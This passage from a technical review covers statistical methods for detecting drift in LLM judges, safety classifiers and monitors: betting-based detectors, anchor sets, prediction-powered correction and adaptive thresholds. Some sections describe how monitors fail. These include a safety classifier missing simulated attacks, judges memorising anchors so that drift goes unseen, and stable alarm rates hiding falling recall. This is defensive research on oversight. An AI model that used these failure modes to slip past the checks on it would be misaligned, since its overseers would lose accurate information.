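A long quiet period also makes later drift slower to detect. After 500 replies at the normal rate, the gambler's $1 has typically shrunk to about a millionth of a cent. If the rate then doubles, reaching $20 takes about 480 replies instead of 67. A CUSUM avoids this problem. If x − k is the logarithm of the betting factor, S is the logarithm of the wealth of a gambler who is topped up to $1 whenever less than that is left. This keeps the gambler ready for a late change, but Ville's inequality no longer holds because of the added money, so the guarantee is only a limit on how often false alarms occur on average. *E-detectors* (2022) uses this construction to build CUSUM-type detectors that limit this average rate without requiring independent data or exact knowledge of how the measurements scatter.

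### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor applies betting to models that predict probabilities. For each item, it records how much probability the model had given to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. For example, if a model gives an 80% chance that a parcel will arrive within three days, and it arrives after exactly three, the recorded value is 0.8. Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform (PIT). If the model is well calibrated, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

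PITMonitor doesn't test whether they are evenly spread, only whether their pattern stays the same. A model that was always overconfident therefore sets off no alarm until its overconfidence changes. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank each new value among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. Bet that the new rank will fall where earlier ranks have fallen most often, using a histogram with 100 bins.
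3. Because the drift could begin at any item, divide the starting dollar among bets that begin at every possible item t, with a share of 1/(t × (t + 1)) for each.

The shares add up to one dollar, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the values are independent and their distribution never changes, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α. But later bets get smaller shares. A bet that begins at item 2,501 gets about one six-millionth of the dollar and would have to grow 125-million-fold to trigger the alarm alone. On a logarithmic scale, that takes about six times as much evidence as growing 20-fold.

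Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 items before a change and 2,500 after it. A neural network predicted a number for each item, and α was 0.05. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the rest. The table compares its average delay with that of ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages over a window of varying length.

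| Type of change | PITMonitor: items until alarm | ADWIN: items until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

On this benchmark, ADWIN was faster every time and had fewer false alarms, at 0.9%. That rate applies only to these 2,500 stable items. ADWIN limits false alarms within one window, not over a whole stream, so the rate can rise the longer it runs. With their standard settings, four of the other six detectors in the comparison raised false alarms in about 90% of the streams or more.

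The "gradual" result is limited evidence about slow drift because the change began at half strength. For 500 items, half of the data came from the old distribution and half from the new one. The local change is a better model of drift that starts small, because it first affected only part of the range of inputs. PITMonitor took more than three-quarters of the available time to detect it.

PITMonitor also estimates when the change began, which would help a team choose which past decisions to review. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 items for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, but by 1,839 for the local change, because the method tends to pick the point where the shift is strongest instead of where it starts.

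PITMonitor may never detect a small change that follows a long stable period. It ranks each new item against a record of earlier ones, and items from after the change join that record, so the new pattern gradually comes to look normal. The histogram also adapts more slowly as its history grows. After 25,000 stable items, it needs about ten times as many new items to change by the same proportion as it does after 2,500. Farran suggests resetting it periodically.

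The method also needs the true outcome of every item it tests. That suits forecasts whose outcomes arrive automatically, but humans label only a few of the replies an LLM judge scores.

### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, deal with scarce labels directly. At each step, their method receives one item with a true label and 15 without. A second model supplies synthetic labels for all 16, and the true label shows how far the synthetic ones can be trusted. In its simplest form the estimate is

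error rate = synthetic error rate on unlabelled items + (true − synthetic error rate on labelled items)

Suppose the error rate based on synthetic labels is 12% on unlabelled items and 10% on labelled items, where the real rate is 13%. The synthetic labels are 3 percentage points too low on the labelled items, so the corrected estimate for the traffic is 12% plus 3 points, or 15%. This correction, which a later section explains in detail, keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor or drifts, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the same traffic.

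The method averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and calculates a lower bound for the true average that holds at every step at once. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds a cautious estimate of the normal error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising an alarm while the true average stays within the tolerance is at most a chosen level, which was 25% in most of the experiments. The delays would have been longer with the more usual 5%.

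In an image recognition test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the pictures. The error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. The same method with true labels alone raised the alarm at about step 800, and a method with no labels never raised it. In a second test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without. A stronger labelling model led to an earlier alarm, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 for the weakest model tested.

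Synthetic labels shortened the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. They are worth using if they cost little, but the delay was still long. In the question-answering test, the alarm came 300 steps, or 4,800 items, after the harder questions began.

Some of this delay comes from the choice to monitor the average since the start. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they want to detect lasting deterioration, but it makes the method slow on gradual drift. Suppose a chatbot's error rate rises by one percentage point a week and the tolerance is five points. The current error rate passes the limit in week 5, but the average since the start doesn't pass it until week 10, when the current rate is already ten points too high. A long good record makes this worse. After m steps at the normal rate, a jump of size d pushes the average past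 a tolerance ε only after

n = m × ε / (d − ε)

further steps. With a tolerance of five points and a jump of ten, n equals m, so a problem that begins after a good year can last another year before the average passes the limit. A team could restart the average at every recalibration, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

### Detectors that use no labels

Monitoring without labels takes few enough resources to run on every item. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compared three label-free detectors on Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier that screens an AI system's replies before they reach users. One detector was an adapted version of average thresholded confidence (ATC), which measures the share of items on which the classifier has low confidence. A rise in that share is taken as a sign that errors have become more common.

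The researchers allowed each detector a 30% chance of at least one false alarm per stream. ATC raised at least one false alarm in each of the 90 streams that contained no drift. Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the data used to calibrate the detector and 7.3% of the drift-free traffic it then monitored.

Even a difference of 1.2 percentage points adds up to 228 extra low-confidence items over a stream of 19,000, while chance alone would typically account for about 33. Any detector that accumulates evidence will react to such a difference. The wrong baseline is not surprising, because an estimate of 6.1% from the 2,000 items in the calibration period has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The team would need about 57,000 items to reduce that error to a tenth of a point.

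The result does not mean that ATC always fails, because the 90 streams were random variations of a single stream and so all repeat the effect of one bad baseline. With a stricter allowance of 5%, which raises the alarm limit, one version of ATC gave only eight false alarms across the same streams.

The other two detectors did better. One compares the distribution of recent scores with that of a reference period, and it raised no false alarms. Sandoval and Topcu's own detector, which raised 14 false alarms, uses probes on the classifier's activations to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. Both detected all 100 simulated attacks, in which a new kind of harmful request grew steadily from nothing to 30% of traffic. The median alarm came when attacks made up 13.4% of traffic for the score comparison and 11.5% for the probes. By the probes' median alarm, about 7,300 items had passed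 since the attack began, and roughly 420 of them were part of the attack. These results come from simulated attacks on one classifier, and an LLM judge decided which of its verdicts were wrong.

### Why scores can't stand in for accuracy

All of these detectors infer errors from the instrument's own scores or activations. The limits of that inference follow from how accuracy breaks down:

accuracy = sum over all scores of (share of items with that score × share of those items judged correctly)

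Without labels, a team can observe the first factor but not the second. Suppose half of a classifier's verdicts carry a confidence of 0.95 and half a confidence of 0.75, and both figures are right. Its accuracy is 85%. Three later months might look like this:

| | Share of items at 0.95 | Correct at 0.95 | Correct at 0.75 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 95% | 75% | 85% |
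| More hard cases | 30% | 95% | 75% | 81% |
| Unfamiliar wording, but no more errors | 30% | 95% | 81% | 85% |
| New rules make some confident verdicts wrong | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A detector that uses only scores can't distinguish the second row from the third, although accuracy fell in only one of them. A change in scores is therefore not enough to show that accuracy changed. Accuracy can also fall without any change in scores, as in the last row, where it dropped by ten points. This can happen when a shop changes its refund rules, or when a classifier mistakes a new kind of harmful request for a harmless one. Sandoval and Topcu note that missed harmful items tend to have confident "safe" verdicts, where the score carries little information.

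The average confidence equals the accuracy only if the confidence is calibrated on current traffic, and drift can break that calibration. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to relax this condition by replacing the true errors with estimates from a second model and calibrating the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in those estimates. The method detected harmful shifts on several real datasets and controlled false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to verify in use. Those assumptions concern how the estimates behave after a shift, which a team can't check without post-shift labels.

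Label-free alarms can still trigger labelled checks, as in the previous section. Sandoval and Topcu's system responds to each alarm by auditing 300 labelled items. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. They also ran sequences of attacks, adding each attack to the baseline after repairing the detector. Two of the five sequences ended with an attack that caused no alarm. In one of these, earlier attacks made up more than half of the baseline traffic by then. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the system had no labels to determine whether the last attack was doing harm.

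## Using fixed human-labelled items to tell judge drift from system drift

A drift detector can show that a fall in a chatbot's scores is more than noise, but not what caused it. The team should withdraw the latest release if the chatbot got worse, but leave the chatbot alone and recalibrate the judge if the judge got stricter.

The team can't settle the question by trusting the newer judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. Only one upgrade, from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one, robustly improved on the previous judge.

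To tell judge drift from system drift, Li proposes having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that humans have already labelled. If its scores on those items change, the judge has changed.

### From an alarm to a verdict

The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some items with human labels, called the anchor set. The judge scores them all, and the team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the labels.
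2. During monitoring, the software picks one anchor at random at regular positions, such as every fifth item, and has the current judge score it again.
3. An e-process, the betting method from the previous section, accumulates evidence that the gap has moved. There are separate bets for each scoring criterion and for each direction.
4. Other e-processes bet that the product's scores have fallen more than 0.05 below their normal level, separately for each topic and criterion.
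5. If the product's scores raise an alarm first, the software waits for a set number of items, the guard window, to see whether the anchors raise one too.

For a bet that the judge has become stricter, each re-scored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap) / 2

where λ is the size of the bet. Suppose the judge started out 0.05 above the human labels on average, and λ is 2. An anchor with a human label of 0.75 now gets a score of 0.50, so its gap is −0.25 and the wealth grows by 30%. Another anchor with a label of 0.50 gets 0.75, and the wealth shrinks by 20%. While the judge is unchanged, these factors average 1. The software chooses λ from earlier results and bets more when the gap has moved consistently in one direction.

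With five criteria and two directions, ten bets run at once. To keep their combined chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 10%, each must reach 100 before it triggers an alarm. With a guard window of 300 items, the verdicts work like this:

| Alarm from the product's scores | Alarm from the anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Item 700 | None by item 1,000 | System |
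| Item 700 | Item 850 | Judge |
| None, or later | Item 600 | Judge |

If both alarms fire within the window, the verdict is "judge" even if the product has also declined. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. Until the team recalibrates the judge, they can't tell whether the product needs attention too.

### Why a worse product can't move the anchors

The gap on an anchor depends only on the item's text, its human label and the current judge. The text and label are fixed, and the product doesn't affect any of the three. If a chatbot starts giving terrible answers, the items arriving from users change, but the anchors stay the same. So if the judge hasn't changed, the chance of a false "judge" verdict is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however wide the guard window is.

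A "system" verdict is harder to interpret. The judge's scores on the anchors would shift if a new judge version were stricter, but not if the chatbot got worse or if users brought new topics that the judge underrates. Li's rule would return "system" for either of the last two, even though the chatbot is no worse when only the topics have changed. The team still needs fresh human labels on current replies before it withdraws anything.

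### What the anchors detected

Li tested the method on the assistant's answers and the summaries described earlier. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and Li ran every condition 60 times. A cheap judge scored all items, and a strong judge scored 30% of them and all the re-scored anchors. In the first test, Li replaced the strong judge with a newer model, which raised the average scores by at most about 0.07.

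| Anchors | Re-scoring | Answers: detected | Median delay | Summaries: detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th item | 4 of 60 | 660 items | 4 of 60 | 810 items |
| 150 | Every 8th item | 37 of 60 | 652 items | 23 of 60 | 516 items |
| 200 | Every 5th item | 60 of 60 | 498 items | 50 of 60 | 555 items |

The delays cover only the runs that detected the change. The perfect result for answers probably includes two runs where the alarm came before the change, because Li's comparison of detectors appears to leave out such alarms and gives 97% for the same test.

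The number of anchors and the re-scoring rate change together in the table, but the rate probably matters more. The sparsest setting had only 45 anchor re-scorings after the change, compared with 180 in the densest. When Li lowered all of the judge's scores by 0.25, the alarm went off after about 24 re-scorings with 200 anchors and 21 with 50. A larger set represents the traffic better, but each re-scoring yields only one measurement.

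A delay of 498 items is about nine days for the judge that scores 400 replies a week, so the anchors would show this change long before a quarterly check. For a service with thousands of conversations an hour, the same delay lasts only minutes.

The whole system cost about 0.64 times as much as scoring every item with the strong judge. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, the strong judge's sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. At Li's prices, monitoring a stream of 1,200 items costs about $1.20. Human labels cost far more, at $700 for 200 anchors with one label each, using the $3.50 a label assumed earlier, though the team pays this only once per set. A version that cost 0.21 on the same scale used few strong-judge calls and few anchors, and it missed most declines in the product.

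### Too few anchors can put the blame on the product

A stricter judge lowers the scores of new items as well as anchors, so it can trigger the alarm meant to detect a worse product. Whether the drift is attributed to the judge or the product then depends on which alarm fires first, and by how much.

Li tested this with the artificial drop of 0.25 and a guard window of 50 items. With 200 anchors re-scored at every fifth item, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs on answers and 55 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors re-scored at every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

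The alarm on the sparse anchors took about 420 items to fire. In that time the strong judge re-scored 21 anchors but scored about 126 new items, so evidence against the product built up much faster. The product's alarm fired roughly 300 items earlier, and the guard window had closed by the time the anchors' alarm fired.

Having too few anchors is worse than having none. A team without anchors knows that its alarm is ambiguous and may investigate both judge drift and system drift. A team with too few wrongly concludes that the system has drifted, which gives it a seemingly good reason to withdraw a product that works well.

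A wider guard window reduces wrong "system" verdicts. In another test, Li gave the judge a real, stricter prompt, with and without a simultaneous decline in the product. In 120 runs on answers, the method wrongly returned "system" 29 times with a window of 50 items, 18 times with 150 and 10 times with 300. On summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the errors fell from 5 to 1 to 0. The wider window did not reduce detection of real product declines, but the team waits longer for a verdict. It also raised the cost slightly, to about 0.7 on answers.

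The more lenient judge from the first test never led to a "system" verdict, however few anchors Li used. This is weak evidence about the anchors, because the product's alarm is triggered only by falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. Li seems too generous in describing a missed change of this kind as failing safely. The alarm allows declines of up to 0.05, and the new judge added 0.064 to the average helpfulness score, so a product could lose about 0.11 in helpfulness before its measured score fell below the limit.

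The method also missed many declines in output quality when the judge was stable. In the main test, it detected 41 of 60 declines in answers and 56 of 60 in summaries. Li simulated these declines with items that the cheap judge overrated, which made the declines hard to detect. The method detected almost no declines in answers on complexity and verbosity, the two criteria on which the cheap judge was least informative.

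### Repeated z-tests and the Page–Hinkley detector

Li also ran two older detectors on the same anchor scores. The first runs a z-test on the most recent gaps each time a new one arrives, at the usual 5% level. The second, Page–Hinkley, is related to the CUSUM. Li set its alarm limit using 60 separate streams without drift, aiming for false alarms in 10% of streams.

| | E-process | Repeated z-test | Page–Hinkley |
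|---|---|---|---|
| *Assistant's answers* | | | |
| False alarms in streams without drift | 3% | 75% | 8% |
| Detected the more lenient model | 97% | 73% | 8% |
| Detected the stricter prompt | 97% | 73% | 65% |
| *Summaries* | | | |
| False alarms in streams without drift | 3% | 67% | 3% |
| Detected the more lenient model | 83% | 83% | 40% |
| Detected the stricter prompt | 100% | 83% | 100% |

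The z-test raises many false alarms, so its short median delay of 130 items for the lenient model on answers is weak evidence that it detects drift quickly. Of its 60 alarms, 16 came before the change. Without any drift, it still raised an alarm in 45 of 60 streams by the end, so most of the alarms after the change would probably have come anyway.

Page–Hinkley kept its false alarms within the target, but on answers it detected the lenient model no more often than it raised false alarms. It did much better on larger changes, detecting the stricter prompt on summaries in every run, with a median delay of 248 items compared with 205 for the e-process. The comparison therefore favours the e-process mainly for small changes. It also covers only one CUSUM-type setup, and a version tuned to small shifts might have done better.

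### When the date of the change is known

A team that knows when its judge will change can compare the old and new versions directly, which takes fewer items. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam graded from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer version. From the older version to the newer, the average score rose in two pairs and fell in three, by between 19 and 133 points.

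The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. A school that made this change between two year groups would see an apparent decline of 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

Re-scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. The smallest shift required about 100 essays. Sunkavalli estimated these figures by repeatedly drawing small samples of the same essays, in an analysis added after the pre-registered tests. The analysis averaged three scores per essay, which reduces noise.

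The paired test needs fewer items partly because it compares each essay with itself. Li's method compares the gap on a randomly chosen anchor with the average gap of the whole set, so differences between anchors add noise. Subtracting each anchor's starting gap should trigger alarms earlier, although Li did not test this.

The paired test also shows that detecting a change in the judge doesn't require human labels, since the old judge's scores can serve as the baseline. The labels are needed to tell whether the new judge agrees with humans more or less than the old one did. An anchor alarm can mean that the judge has improved, as may have happened when Jigsaw retrained Perspective.

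A set large enough to detect a change may be too small to correct it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that rescaling a judge's scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated anchors.

### Which items make good anchors

The shift measured on anchors can differ considerably from the shift in real traffic. Zhang and Yang compared judge versions on 48 anchors and on a larger pool of 220 research proposals. They chose 12 anchors because they were sound, 12 because they had known flaws and 24 without regard to quality. They measured each shift in standard deviations of the judges' scores:

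| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

For Gemma, the pool result is also compatible with no shift. The newer Gemma was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the best. The average shift therefore depends on the mix of weak and strong proposals among the anchors. With equal numbers from each third, the newer judge looks 0.06 stricter, and if half of the anchors are weak proposals, it looks 0.24 stricter.

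The fixed human-labelled items, or anchors, should resemble the traffic in topic and quality. If they include extra flawed items to test whether the judge can still recognize them, the team should weight the results to match the mix in the traffic. The team should also keep sound and flawed items in fixed proportions. When Zhang and Yang drew sets of eight anchors at random, they could not calculate how well the judge separated sound items from flawed ones in 62% of the sets.

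Li's method can also miss serious damage, because it tracks only the average gap, in which upward and downward changes cancel. Zhang and Yang suggest three tests before a new judge goes into use. The team first checks whether more than half of the scores fall on one value or the judge no longer separates good items from flawed ones. If either is true, the team should not use the judge. It then checks whether the ranking of items has changed more than it does when the same judge scores them twice. If so, the team re-scores old items or keeps the old judge. If only the average has moved, the team recalibrates.

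About 24 anchors with repeated scores usually led to the same diagnosis as all 48 when the new judge was working properly. This doesn't show that 24 are enough to notice an unannounced change as it happens, which is Li's purpose, or guarantee the right diagnosis for the full traffic. On the GPT pair, the two versions disagreed on whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the larger pool.

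### Where the method remains untested

Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its 60 repetitions provide less evidence than 60 independent tests would, because they reshuffle about 1,500 items per collection and involve only two real changes to one judge. Li also stored one score per item from each judge version and reused it. A live judge may score the same anchor differently each time, which adds noise to the gap and makes the starting average inexact. As with the label-free detectors in the previous section, even a small error in the baseline can eventually cause a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce that risk.

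All the changes were sudden and came early. If a provider moves 10% of calls to a new version, a shift that will eventually reach 0.07 first appears in the anchors as only 0.007. Slow drift caused by changing traffic does not appear in the anchors at all, because the judge has not changed.

A long stable period delays detection here too, because the size of the bet depends on the average of all past gaps. In Li's tests, the software had re-scored about 60 anchors before the change, and re-scoring another 100 moved the average more than 60% of the way to its new level. After 2,000 stable re-scorings, which would take 25 weeks at 400 replies a week, another 100 would move it less than 5% of the way.

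Li pools the anchors from all topics, so a change confined to one topic can disappear in the average. If a new judge marks programming answers 0.20 lower and those answers make up a tenth of the anchors, the average gap moves by only 0.02. Separate bets for each topic would reveal the change more clearly, but each bet would have fewer anchors and a higher alarm limit.

Anchors can also leak into training data. A judge that has learned the human labels will stay close to them on the anchors even if it drifts on everything else. Both of Li's collections are public, so this could happen with later models. Sunkavalli tested for leakage by giving eleven of the models the first 150 words of public essays and checking whether they could continue them. None of the 22 tests found signs of memorization, but this method detects only text that a model can reproduce nearly word for word. A team can reduce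 the risk by writing or collecting private anchors and never using them to tune the judge's prompt. Re-scoring still sends the anchors' text to the provider, but the team can keep the labels in-house.

Finally, the labels can go out of date. If a shop shortens its refund period, an old anchor may carry a good grade for an answer that is now wrong. A judge with up-to-date instructions will mark the answer down and set off a false alarm, while one with outdated instructions will match the label. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors against the current standard. Before retiring the old set, the team should have the same judge score both sets. Otherwise it can't tell whether the gap changed because of the new labels or because the judge had drifted.

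## Correcting scores and thresholds continuously

A team that finds drift can leave the judge as it is and subtract the estimated bias from its average score, or it can change the judge's prompt, the monitor's threshold or the reward model itself. A corrected average is enough for a quarterly report, but not for a monitor that classifies each conversation as it arrives or a reward model whose individual scores are used in training.

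### A few human labels can correct a large average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many automated scores with a small number of trusted labels. For a judge, their estimate is

corrected average = judge's average over all items + average of (human − judge) over a random labelled sample

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 replies an average of 0.80. Human graders score another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same traffic, and give them 0.06 less than the judge does on average. The corrected average is 0.74, with a 95% margin of error of

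1.96 × √( variance of (human − judge) / labelled items + variance of judge's scores / all items )

If the standard deviation is 0.25 for the differences and 0.2 for the judge's scores, the margin is about 0.035. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 labels, so scoring 100,000 replies instead of 10,000 would narrow it by less than 0.001.

The team could also average the 200 human scores without using the judge. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin would be 0.042. The judge's scores are therefore worth roughly 85 extra labels, or about $300 at the $3.50 a label assumed earlier. A more erratic judge can make the estimate worse than using the human scores alone. If the differences between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin would grow to 0.056.

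A refined version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass/fail judges the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen independently of the sample's labels. The software usually estimates λ from those same labels, which matters little in large samples but can matter in small ones.

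*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered estimates sometimes do worse than human labels alone when labels are very scarce. The paper's software requires at least 15 labelled items before reporting statistics on a judge. In the example above, 15 labels would leave a margin of about 0.13, far too wide to reveal most of the drift described so far.

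### Why the labels have to be fresh

The correction still works when the judge drifts because the drift enters both terms and cancels out. If the judge becomes 0.05 more generous, its average rises to 0.85 and the average difference moves to −0.11. The result is still 0.74, and the team doesn't need to know that the judge changed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate in their risk monitor stays unbiased even if λ changes from round to round, provided λ depends only on earlier rounds.

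If the team reuses last quarter's difference of −0.06, it reports 0.79. It can avoid this error by running the current judge on the old labelled replies. Fiedler notes that a team can replace a judge this way without buying new labels. But the old replies came from last quarter's chatbot and users, so the team can't use them to detect whether the judge errs differently on current replies.

Fiedler's experiments show how badly borrowed labels can mislead. One standard correction for pass/fail judges uses the judge's two error rates:

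true share = (judge's pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

He applied it to two models that had answered biology questions with known answers. Measured against the known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by only 9 points on Gemma's answers, compared with 38 points on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7 points) missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends making weaker claims rather than looking for a better formula.

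If a chatbot has changed a lot since last year, using last year's labels carries the same risk as using labels from a different model.

The team should also spread its labels over the quarter in proportion to traffic. The bias of the 13-week judge averages 0.065 over the quarter but reaches 0.13 at the end. If all the labels come from the final week, the team subtracts 0.13 from the quarterly average, and the corrected average is 0.065 too low.

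A sample that deliberately favours some items needs weights. About 54% of the explanations in Kong and colleagues' benchmark were failures, a far higher share than in what the Netflix system generates, so results on it don't show how often live explanations fail. A team that knows how common each kind of item is in its traffic can correct for such an imbalance by weighting each kind by its share. Suppose refund questions make up half of a sample but only 10% of traffic, and human scores are 0.10 below the judge's on refund questions and 0.02 below on all others. The unweighted average difference is −0.06, but weighting by traffic gives the correct figure, 0.1 × (−0.10) + 0.9 × (−0.02) = −0.028.

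### Translating judge scores into outcomes

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) adjusts individual scores, which prediction-powered correction leaves unchanged. It learns a map from judge scores to the outcome the team cares about, such as an expert's rating. In its simplest form, the map gives the average outcome at each score in a labelled sample, and a higher score can never map to a lower outcome. A second version also uses the length of the reply, because judges often favour long replies regardless of quality. To estimate a system's quality, the software averages the mapped scores over all replies and adds the average error that remains on the labelled ones.

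A map learned on one system may not suit another, so Landesberg and Narayan test it before reusing it. They recommend labelling 50 to 200 replies from each new system or period and checking whether

average of (outcome − mapped score) = 0

If the average clearly differs from zero, the team should refit the map or stop reporting absolute scores for that system.

They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Five systems answered every prompt, including one instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the outcomes treated as true.

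With outcomes for 5% of the full set, the method ordered 99% of the pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. Across all sample sizes and label shares, the figure was 94%. Raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, so the gain in ranking was modest. Absolute accuracy improved much more. The typical error fell from 0.083 to 0.026, and 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, whereas intervals computed from raw scores never did. These accuracy figures exclude the unhelpful system, which failed the test because the map overrated it by 0.31. The other three systems that Landesberg and Narayan tested passed.

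The reference was another language model, so the experiment shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive one, which may be easier than predicting people's judgments. Landesberg and Narayan list drift as one way the map can fail and advise repeating the test on fresh labels, but they did not follow a judge over time.

Passing the test is weak evidence when the sample is small. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, a test with 50 labels detects an average error of 0.05 only 29% of the time, and one with 200 labels detects it 81% of the time. The test also misses errors that cancel out in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing separate score ranges where more is at stake.

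The map has a further weakness that matters for drift. Take the pass/fail judge from earlier that gets one reply in ten wrong. If half of the replies are acceptable when the team learns the map, a pass translates to 0.9 and a fail to 0.1. Later, 90% of replies are acceptable and the judge passes 82% of them. The mapped average is then

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.76

when it should be 0.90. The formula with the two error rates gives (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern in a separate experiment. When they learned the map on data with 30% or 70% positive outcomes and applied it where 51% were positive, it was off by about 0.14. The error-rate formula stayed within 0.007. When the two mixes matched, though, the map was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032. A team that expects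 its mix of good and bad replies to change should refit the map often or use the error-rate formula.

### Rolling recalibration and adaptive thresholds

For probability forecasts and monitors, the simplest continuous repair is rolling recalibration. The team refits the probabilities or the threshold on the most recent labelled cases and drops the oldest ones as new ones arrive. A long window contains outdated cases, and a short one contains too few. The 13-week judge illustrates the tradeoff. Its bias grows by 0.01 a week, and suppose that the team labels 20 replies a week, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and subtracts the average bias over the window:

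| Window | Error from old cases | Error from noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 weeks | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 13 weeks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.068 |

Updating from the latest week alone is about as bad as averaging over the whole quarter.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust after every outcome instead. Their method applies to forecasts that give a range, such as a range for tomorrow's stock market volatility that should contain the real value 90% of the time. The software sets the width from the sizes of past errors. If its current error level is 0.1, it makes the range wide enough to have covered 90% of recent outcomes. After each new outcome it moves the level:

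new level = old level + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The steps cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, the observed miss rate after T forecasts is within about 181/T of the target. The bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, which is a weak guarantee, and 1.8 points after 10,000.

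In practice the method did much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and plotted four on which a fixed error level had clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target over two-year windows. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the ranges swing more. The best value depends on how fast the data are shifting, which nobody knows beforehand. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives guarantees that don't require knowing this speed and that adapt when it changes.

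The guarantee covers only the number of misses. When the level falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. A forecaster could therefore hit its 10% target exactly with useless forecasts, by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

### How a steady false-positive rate can hide falling recall

Adaptive thresholds for monitors have a similar weakness. A monitor's owners seldom learn whether an unflagged conversation was harmful, so they can't count every error. But harmful conversations are so rare that the share of traffic that triggers an alarm nearly equals the false-positive rate. The software can hold that share at 1% without labels by raising the threshold when it gets too many alarms and lowering it when it gets too few.

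Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful conversations both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
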